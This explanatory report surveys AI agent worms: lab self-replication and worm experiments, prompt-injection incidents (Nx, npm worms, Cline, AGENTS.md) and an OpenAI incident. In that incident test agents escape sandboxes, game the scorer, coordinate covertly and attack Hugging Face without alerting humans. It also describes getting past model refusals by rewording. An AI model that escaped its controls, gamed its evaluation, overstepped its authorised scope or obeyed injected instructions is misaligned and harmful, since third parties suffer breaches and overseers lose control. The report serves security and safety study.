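1. The copy looks for other machines on the network and picks one that no other copy is attacking.
2. It works out what software the machine runs and where it might be weak.
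3. It tries to break in and gain an administrator's control.
4. It installs and starts a new copy of itself, which begins again at step 1.

Copies of the worm share the passwords they find. A copy on a machine without a GPU sends its prompts to a model on a machine that has one, so the worm can also use devices too small to run a model.

On average, the worm correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 of the 33 machines, gained an administrator's control of 23.1 (70 per cent) and started a copy of itself on 20.4. The longest chains reached seven generations, and the average was 5.1. The paper says that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, which Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*, rounds to nearly three-quarters. That figure appears to be the share of the 31.3 machines where the worm had already found a weakness.

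The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Only 44 per cent of attempts to gain control succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. The worm made up for these failures through repetition, since another copy could return to the same machine and try a different approach.

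Three additional machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It looked up the flaws in a library of published vulnerabilities, and for two of them a single document with public instructions was enough. Guan and colleagues think such a worm could start using a new flaw within hours of its publication, before most organisations have installed the patch. A person or an automatic feed would have to keep the library up to date.

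### What the researchers had prepared

The researchers planted at least one weakness on every machine. Some were known flaws in outdated software, and others were the kind carelessness causes, such as default passwords and bad settings. They came from standard lists of weaknesses that attackers use, so each was realistic, but no ordinary company has one on every machine. The machines ran no antivirus or other defensive software, and each could reach all the others.

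The researchers also wrote a lot of software around the model, because on its own the model tended to lose track of what it was doing and repeat attacks that had failed. The software divides an attack into eight phases, checks that the model has completed each one before it starts the next, and supplies advice suited to the situation. The model also often made mistakes when installing the worm on a new machine, so the researchers wrote tools to do most of the installation and left the model to deal with problems the tools couldn't handle. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over.

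The result therefore depends on a particular combination of model and software. Guan and colleagues accept this and argue that earlier tests underestimated small models because they gave them too little support. An attacker could download a similar model today but would have to build the software.

In the week-long runs, the worm's model ran on a shared pool of GPUs instead of stolen ones, because the team had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several test networks at once. In a separate test with real GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm installed and started both the model and a new copy of itself in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts. The researchers have therefore shown that the worm can spread for a week and that it can run its model on stolen GPUs, but they have not shown it doing both together. They say the shared pool did not increase the number of machines the worm reached but may have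 made it faster.

Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost per new infection at zero, because victims pay for the hardware and electricity. This marginal cost excludes the work of building the worm and acquiring the first GPU, which their scenario assumes the attacker has already stolen from an earlier victim.

### Copying a whole model

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested a narrower question, whether an AI system could copy itself to another machine. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports that systems based on two models succeeded in more than half of trials. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test in which 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, including some with models small enough for a personal computer.

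According to the Fudan researchers' project page, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, the system in these tests copied itself to a device it already had access to, so the researchers did not need to plant a weakness. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique of the first paper, accepts that the systems copied themselves but argues that researchers should ask what kinds of red line there are and which systems can cross them.

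In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave an agent the name of a server. They told it to break in, find the login details, and install a working copy of a model and its agent software. The server had a suitable GPU and ran a web application with one easily exploited flaw. The researchers had also stored the server's login details where someone who exploited the flaw could find them.

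| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Only the two Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of the larger Qwen model instead.

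The success rate rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4 to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6 in nine months. Opus 4 had already gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, but it usually failed afterwards, when it had to move a very large file and get the model running. Better hacking therefore does not explain the rise. The break-in was too easy to show whether the newer models were better at hacking.

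Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved successful copies from each hop in a laboratory chain and used them as starting points for many attempts at the next. Excluding refusals, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of runs at the first hop, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. With only one attempt at each hop, all three would have succeeded about once in a thousand tries. A real worm could try again, as the Toronto worm did.

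The smaller Qwen model then completed a chain across four rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one prompt on the first server, and it reached the other three, each with a different planted flaw, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further help. They had set up each server so that the name in the prompt led to the next one, which meant the model did not have to look for targets.

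### Doubts about real networks

Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were cautious about Palisade's results. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence called the experiment a series of fairly standard break-in tasks. He said that copying a full model is much harder than copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently copy itself because it needs too much hardware. The experts also expected transfers of that size to look suspicious on a monitored network.

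The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes, which takes about 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. Air and colleagues argue that large transfers are routine where people work with AI, and that their agents moved the files in several ways, so defenders can't look for a single pattern. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, far less than the median of ten days they cite for a company to detect an intrusion. Their argument applies well to an AI company with racks of GPUs. A 119-gigabyte transfer would be unusual in Ana's office, but her computers probably couldn't run the model anyway.

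The Toronto worm needs to copy the model only to machines with GPUs, which made up 5 of the 33 in its test network. That reduces traffic but makes the worm depend on those machines. If defenders disconnected every machine running the model, the remaining copies of the worm would have no model to query. Guan and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the worm has no single point of failure and would survive the loss of any subset of infected machines.

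Both teams agree that their targets were easy. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a suitable GPU, but they did not test this step. Guan and colleagues say they tested whether the worm could reason about realistic weaknesses, not whether it could find a few weak machines in a well-protected network. They deliberately gave it no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise treats the result as better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly.

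Guan and colleagues expect better models to avoid many of the failures. That is plausible for faulty code, the most common problem. Neither experiment included people trying to remove the worm, so it is harder to predict how a better model would do against them.

Researchers also disagree about what a very damaging worm needs. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) considers ordinary worms that people write with AI help. Halstead and Righetti think the main bottleneck is getting an "elite exploit", an attack on widely used software that gives extensive control without the user doing anything. WannaCry and NotPetya, another 2017 worm, both used exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

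Guan and colleagues respond to this general concern about new flaws by arguing that most real attacks exploit known flaws, bad settings and unpatched software. Both claims can be true. A worm that uses reasoning to exploit known weaknesses could spread across a poorly maintained network in days, but it would probably need an exceptionally powerful exploit to hit hundreds of thousands of computers as quickly as WannaCry did.

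Halstead and Righetti also surveyed a small group of security experts and forecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents were asked to assume that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because the survey took place before Mythos showed how much better models had become at developing exploits.

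### No provider account to close

When an agent uses a model that a company hosts, every request goes through an account that the company can trace or close. The Toronto worm sends its requests to a model on a victim's computer, so no provider receives them. The developer of an open-weight model can't switch off a downloaded copy or see who is running it.

The model's own refusals offer little protection. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests refused in 62 per cent of its first-hop runs, but its refusals were inconsistent and the researchers could avoid them by rewording the request. An attacker can also train a downloaded model not to refuse.

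Some company may still have an account or download record connected to the worm. If the attacker rents the first GPU, the rental company has a customer record. Some of Palisade's agents also downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying it from the previous machine, though nobody had told them to. The website's records would show a download to the victim's server. A future worm could also steal victims' access keys for commercial models, which Guan and colleagues chose not to let their worm do. The provider could then close the account linked to the stolen keys, but that account would belong to a victim.

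Records on the infected machines may not be reliable either. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, without being instructed to. The researchers therefore checked each machine independently for signs that a copy was running, rather than relying on the worm's logs alone. They also kept the controls that contained the worm outside the virtual machines, where it could not change them.

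## What has happened outside the laboratory?

Attackers have used AI agents in real attacks since at least August 2025, and self-copying malware has spread among programmers' computers since September 2025. An agent worm's payload must also pass from agent to agent, so neither development is an agent worm by itself.

Most of the recorded cases involve npm, a public registry where JavaScript programmers publish packages of code for others to install. A package can include a script that runs as soon as somebody installs it. An attacker who obtains the publisher's token, a kind of password for programs, can release a new version with such a script under the publisher's name.

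### Nx, August 2025

On 26 August 2025, an attacker used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool installed about 6 million times a week. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own report, that the malicious versions stayed on npm for four hours. Their installation script searched the computer for access keys and other secrets, then published what it found in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

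The script also checked whether the victim's computer had the command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If it did, the script started the AI assistant with approval requests switched off and told it to list files that might hold secrets. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, call this one of the first documented attacks of its kind.

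The assistants often failed to help the attacker. Wiz, a cloud security company, collected leaked data from more than a thousand victims, and its report *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that about half had one of the three tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. The attacker rewrote the prompt during the attack, and one version told the assistant that it was an authorised penetration tester, someone hired to probe a system's security, which led to refusals. Gemini refused less often, but its default settings confined it to the current folder in almost a quarter of cases. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and produced 14 or 15 harmless files.

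The AI step stole files in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files that Wiz examined contained fewer than 100 working secrets. The part of the script that didn't use AI did far more damage, exposing secrets belonging to over 1,700 users. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public.

The attacker got in through ordinary code injection and did not need an AI agent. He put commands in the title of a proposed change to Nx's code, and an automatic check ran them without any language model reading the title. *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, a personal blog post, says the faulty check was labelled "Generated with Claude Code", so an AI assistant may have written the flaw. The malware did not spread by itself. Neither Strumpflohner nor Wiz describes it publishing further infected packages, and the attacker ran the second stage with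 his own script.

### The npm worms

Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, is an ordinary program that spreads by itself. It steals the npm and GitHub tokens on each programmer's computer, then uses them to insert itself into the packages and repositories that the programmer is allowed to change. Later worms in the same style also targeted AI assistants.

| Worm | Reported reach | Part played by AI assistants |
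|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025 | About 800 packages | None reported |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | At least 19 packages | Hidden instructions get them to hand over secrets |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | More than 170 packages | Their start-up settings launch the malware |
| Miasma, June 2026 | 32 Red Hat packages; GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories | Their start-up settings launch the malware |

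The figure for Shai-Hulud comes from SecurityWeek. The figures for the two latest worms come from SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* (2026), which summarises a review of incidents by the security organisation OWASP. OWASP also reports that the packages in the May wave had over 518 million downloads. This count measures how widely people used the packages, and the number of infected machines is probably much smaller. OpenAI confirmed that two of its employees' devices were infected.

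Socket, a company that scans software packages, discovered SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that spread through packages with names close to those of popular tools, including Claude Code and OpenClaw. A programmer who mistyped a name could install one. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* explains that the worm changes git's settings so that every repository the user later creates or copies contains its code. It also registers a malicious tool server with assistants such as Claude Desktop and Cursor. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to tools.

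An assistant connected to this server reads the tool descriptions, which contain a prompt injection. If it follows the injected instructions, it collects secrets and passes them to the server, and the malware sends them to the attacker with everything else it has stolen. The assistant is a confused deputy only in the theft, since the worm spreads through stolen accounts and git settings. SC Media reports that Socket thinks the attackers were still testing the worm, because its component for altering its own code was switched off.

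Mini Shai-Hulud uses assistants differently, by adding its own command to a project's settings file. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, can run a command from that file at the start of every session, a feature that programmers use for chores such as loading credentials, as Tenable points out. According to Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, when a programmer opens a copied repository in Claude Code, the worm's command silently downloads and runs a program that searches more than 130 file locations for credentials. VentureBeat reports that the worm does the same in VS Code, a popular code editor.

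The software runs this command without involving the language model. Training a model to ignore prompt injections therefore would not help, and it is misleading to say that the worm tricks the agent. The worm hides in the agent software, much as other malware has long hidden in an operating system's list of start-up programs.

Miasma, also known as Hades, uses the same hiding place and spreads quickly. With one stolen GitHub token, it adds settings files for several coding tools to every repository the victim can change, according to Fogel (2026) of the security company Pillar. Dataminr found 15 tools listed in published code said to be Miasma's. One of the files contains rules for Cursor, written as text for the model to read. When Miasma spreads through that file, the agent probably does have to obey an instruction, although a program still makes the copies.

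Fogel says that the worm reached 73 Microsoft repositories. Kurmi, in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, says that GitHub disabled 73 on 5 June after somebody used a contributor's compromised account to add a malicious change to one of them. GitHub may have disabled the others as a precaution, so 73 is best read as an upper limit.

Miasma also labelled its changes with the author name "claude". Git lets people enter any name, and Fogel warns that this one was forged. An investigator who trusted the label would have concluded that somebody's AI agent had written the malicious files.

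### Moltbook, January 2026

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous at the end of January 2026, had more of the conditions for an agent worm. Its agents read and answer each other's posts around the clock. On 2 February, Fortune (2026) warned that prompt injections could spread there on a mass scale, but did not report that this had happened.

Moltbook's first serious problem was an ordinary security hole. Researchers at Wiz found a key in the website's code that let anyone read and change nearly everything in its database, including access tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. With an agent's token, an outsider could post as that agent. Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts and place prompt injections in them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*. Neowin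 reported that after the site's first repair, Wiz showed it could still change posts. The founder, Matt Schlicht, had earlier said in a post quoted by the AI Incident Database that AI wrote all the site's code.

The security hole would have let an attacker put a payload into other agents' posts without getting any agent to repeat it. There are no reports that anyone other than researchers used the access this way.

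Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, an average of nearly 90 each. Gal Nagli of Wiz told CTech that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple script, that people could post while posing as agents, and that the site had no way to check. These findings cast doubt on the view, which 404 Media noted among some enthusiasts, that Moltbook was an experiment in what agents talk about without human control.

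These facts do not show how many posts people wrote, because one person can own 90 agents that all write their own posts, and a script can register a million accounts that never post. Nagli showed that people could post and that readers couldn't recognise their posts as human. Even when a model wrote a post, its owner may have told it what to say. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that this new internet was "not verifiable".

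SecurityWeek reports that the security firm Permiso found agents that somebody had instructed to attack other agents with injections. Researchers who sampled the site's posts found injection payloads in about 2.6 per cent of them.

But these are counts of attempts, and establishing even one hop would require showing that an agent obeyed a payload and posted it again for others to read. No published account of Moltbook documents a series of such hops. In Clawstagram, a laboratory imitation of the site, they happened only when a script copied the payload.

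A real chain of infection on Moltbook would also be hard to prove. If 50 agents post the same text, the cause could be a worm, but it could equally be one person with 50 accounts or an outsider editing the database. The posts alone can't show which, because they don't include what each agent had in its context when it wrote. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* similarly says that nobody could be sure of identities there because verification was weak and keys were poorly protected.

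### Cline, February 2026

A prompt injection probably started a real attack in the case of Cline, a popular open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up Claude to automatically read every new issue, or problem report, on their GitHub page and write a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine that handled it.

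Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how an attacker could use this to release his own version of Cline:

1. The attacker opens an issue. Its title tells Claude to install a helper package before doing anything else.
2. Claude installs the package, whose installation script runs the attacker's program.
3. The program fills the project's cache, a store of files that different automatic processes share, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub deletes the older files to make room, and the program puts altered files in their place.
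4. At about two in the morning, the process that builds Cline's nightly release loads the altered files. They send the attacker the tokens for publishing Cline.
5. The attacker publishes whatever he likes as a new version.

An agent carries out only step 2. The other steps are ordinary hacking, and Khan had already released a tool that automates steps 3 and 4. When he tried the injection on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time.

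Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without an answer. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the process within half an hour. By then somebody else had found the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account called "glthub-actions", spelled with an L to resemble an official GitHub name, had opened it on 28 January. The issue's title contained an injection that matched tests Khan had left in a public repository. Five minutes later the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

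On 10 February, an anonymous email told Khan that its sender had working credentials for Cline. He forwarded the claim, and Cline replied that it had cancelled all the old tokens, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February somebody used the one that still worked to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed up for about eight hours. Cline reported in its account of the incident, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), that the only change apart from the version number was a line that also installed OpenClaw but did not start it. Cline found no theft of user data.

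*Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads and that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The headline repeated by LWN, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), treats each download as a separate machine. One person may download a package several times, and automatic build systems download packages too, so the number of affected people was probably lower.

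The evidence for the injection is good but incomplete. Rizwan confirms that the flaw existed and that an outsider used the npm token, but describes the injection only as something an attacker could have done. Khan found failures in the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the work of his own tool. He called the issue-reading process the most obvious way in, but was not sure. The issue that Bargury recovered fits with both accounts, but his report does not include a log of Claude obeying it, which would be direct proof. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* sensibly says that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the injection.

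Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Bargury is highly confident about the role of the "glthub-actions" account, but not about who was behind it. The same account had tested a different attack on a repository that another company, New Relic, had set up for people who look for security flaws. For this reason, and because the payload at Cline was harmless, Bargury thinks the attacker was probably one of them, demonstrating a point.

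His title refers to three agents. An attack on Claude, which handled issues, led to an altered version of the coding agent Cline, which installed the personal agent OpenClaw. No instruction passed from one agent to the next, as it would with a worm. Claude read the injection, but the attacker reached Cline's users with a stolen token, and OpenClaw was installed with no instructions to follow.

### A file in the Downloads folder, October 2026

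An attack reported in October 2026 used one of the persistent instruction files that AgentWorm exploits. The company Forever Security says it found a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file looked like ordinary engineering notes. It contained instructions for any agent that read it to install an npm package with malware and send the attacker session tokens, which would let the attacker use the victim's accounts.

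Forever Security could not determine how the file got there. It suspects that a compromised website made the customer's browser save it, since browsers save some files to Downloads without asking. An agent started in that folder would read the file as instructions for the current project. The company reproduced the attack with Codex and Claude Code. It does not expect a patch from either vendor, because the agents are supposed to follow AGENTS.md.

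Forever Security is the only source for this incident, and it sells protection against such attacks. It reports one affected computer and says it stopped the attack before any serious damage, which leaves open how much the customer's agent had already done. The laboratory tests show that agents can obey such a file, but not where this one came from or how many others exist. Nothing in the report suggests that the file told agents to copy it, so even if the account is accurate, this was a prompt injection rather than a worm.

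### One link in an attack, or a worm of agents

Agents have therefore served as one link in real attacks, searching for files in the Nx case and very probably running the first command in the Cline case. As of October 2026, there is no public record of outside attackers releasing a worm that passed from agent to agent unaided. (Some incidents caused by AI companies' own agents involved many agents acting together, but those began without an outside attacker.)

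Demonstrations on working products, such as the worm for Copilot in Word, have come closer. In October 2026, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, described attacks by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the US federal government and others. In these, one agent reads a malicious instruction and passes it to a second agent as a normal task. The second agent trusts the first and carries out a request that it might have refused from an unknown source. In some cases this made a server send requests to internal services that outsiders can't reach.

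Mohiuddin calls the technique "protocol pivoting". Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers it a kind of prompt injection, and that seems right, since the new element is whom the second agent trusts. The flaw in a Google database tool had a severity score of 8 out of 10, and the one in a Rapid7 product scored 2.7. Both companies have fixed the flaws. The demonstrations show an instruction passing from one agent to another in real software, but not one that keeps copying itself.

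Attackers may have had little reason to build an agent worm so far. Miasma already places files where coding agents will read them, and those files could also instruct the agents to copy them into the next repository. A program with a stolen token is more reliable, though, because it copies the files the same way each time, while an agent may refuse, forget or rewrite the text. An agent worm becomes more useful where there is no token to steal, for example between two companies connected only by agents that email each other.

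## Can agents spread harmful goals when nobody attacks them?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could hack. Most of them joined the attack after other agents described it on a message board that the agents had made. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face or to contact each other, and no outsider had planted a payload in what they read.

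Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI gave its own in a technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is by three researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whom OpenAI allowed in to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

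The three spent six unpaid days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. There was far too much to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important except where the report notes it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at those seven days, so nearly everything known about May and June comes from OpenAI.

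### A note in the package store

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, and many of the agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact each other. They sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared store of packages on its own servers. The agents could save things to this store as well as fetch them.

On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a protein data file that it couldn't access. It reasoned that an agent working elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, other agents exploring the store found notes like this and began to leave their own. Most of the dates that follow come from OpenAI's technical report.

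| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training leave notes in the store, and others find them |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the store |
| 4–6 July | The agents' heavy traffic knocks out the store; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the notes |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests, and agents start a new board |
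| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and posts them on the board |
| 11 July | Agents begin running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters; a security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |

The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and reached the internet, and then Hugging Face's internal systems. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories and some other private data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, a day after comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

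OpenAI could have found out much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. Staff following up a security alert on 27 June found the message board but advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled the outage a week later did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered.

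The second board grew much faster than the first. Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on its task noticed that it could create folders in the store, and that other agents could read the folders' names. It made a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. According to Wijk and colleagues, by the end of 13 July the board had about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part in either.

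### The 198 unsolved tasks

The test the agents were taking, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag, which proves it broke in. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks. These make up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

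Some of the tasks are probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. That is more than the share of unsolved tasks, presumably because an agent can sometimes get the flag another way.

OpenAI concludes that these tasks drove agents to the board. The 93 per cent figure supports this, but the time agents had may explain part of that figure. An agent stops when it solves its task, so the agents still running once the board existed were mostly those that had not solved theirs. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason for longer, and some had far larger reasoning allowances than its customers can buy.

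OpenAI names four patterns that contributed to the incident:

- Reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend.
- Persistence on tasks that seemed impossible.
- Unauthorised communication.
- Agents adopting goals from one another.

Reward hacking and persistence explain why an agent would look for a way around its task, but we need communication and goals adopted from other agents to explain why hundreds of agents with different tasks attacked the same company.

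Training had encouraged this behaviour, partly on purpose. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI teaches its models to collaborate through an official messaging tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to situations where they didn't have it. An agent would save a note for its own use or to test the store, and a second agent would find the note and realise that another agent was there.

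Training also rewarded some cheating by accident. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high score. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model and found that agents probed their surroundings more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication hardly changed, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. These trends come from a single run, so they fit OpenAI's explanation but don't rule out others.

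### How one agent's goal became another's

Agents on the board soon divided up the work. Some looked for security flaws, others looked for passwords, and others gave out jobs. About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and told it what remained to be done. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, about a tenth of all such assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed part of it on. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work traceable to the newcomer.

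Many agents stopped working on their own tasks. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Others gave up their chance of passing so that the group could learn something. Finding out how the test handled a crash, for example, required an agent to shut down the program it was supposed to break into. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent promised to do it, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it that its score was already worthless, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The first agent decided to comply, but Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

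The clearest case of one agent overcoming another's doubts comes from OpenAI. An agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but paused because its instructions covered the test's target and not an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote that authorisation had arrived, and went ahead. But no agent on the board had any authority over Hugging Face's servers, so the message could not give it permission.

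According to OpenAI, this happened because agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. This resembles prompt injection, except that the agent posting "GO" was from the same set of tests and involved in the same project, not an attacker posing as a colleague.

The attack spread quickly. Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were attacking Hugging Face. Then one agent showed that it could read files on the company's servers, another did the same and posted instructions, and hundreds stopped their other work to join. The share rose to over 90 per cent, though some of these agents may have taken part only briefly.

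These agents may have needed little persuading. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model list the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest period. Of these, 97 hoped to learn something about how the test would score them, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the group. They had wanted to pass the test from the start, and attacking Hugging Face looked like a new way to do it. The board therefore mostly spread a plan, which agents adopted because it suited a goal they already had. Only the agents that gave up their own tasks had clearly replaced their own goal with the group's.

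Restraint could also spread, though less often. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked on the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first obeyed. The agent that cast the veto was the one that had found the tokens and opened the way into Hugging Face's servers. Some agents left the board when they saw what the others were doing. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

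### What they wanted from Hugging Face

The first explanation of the attack was that the agents were trying to steal the answers to ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, saying that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". In its account of 26 August, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident.

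Wijk and colleagues disagree, and think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, agents had discovered how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. But some had read the paper describing the test, and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw. An agent with an impossible task could not pass such a check honestly. So the agents on the board set out to trick the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face's systems would hold clues, such as records of earlier runs.

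About 60 per cent of the 100 sampled agents were acting mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because an AI model did the classifying, the investigators had no time to check it in detail, and an agent might look for another agent's records either to understand the scorer or to find solutions.

The order of events is better evidence. Agents had a way to compute the answers by 9 July, and the attack on Hugging Face's servers began two days later. If they had only wanted answers, most would have had little reason to join. OpenAI itself reports that most agents already had the correct flag and kept attacking because they believed it was not enough. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI uses "cheating" for the whole effort, while Wijk and colleagues separate the search for answers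 from the search for a way to make the answers count.

The agents feared a check that did not exist. OpenAI ran its own version of the scorer, which checked only the flag. Any agent could have passed by submitting the answer it had worked out on the first night, and the break-in did not raise any agent's score.

### Was it a worm?

The message board had some of an agent worm's features, but it differed in how the text reached new agents.

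Unlike a worm's payload, which each infected agent must write out again for the next one, a message on the board could reach hundreds of agents in its original form. The agents found the board themselves, usually while looking for a way around an impossible task, so the board was more like a contaminated well than a person passing on a disease. The reproduction number is not very informative here because a newcomer had read messages from many agents, and nobody can tell which of them "infected" it.

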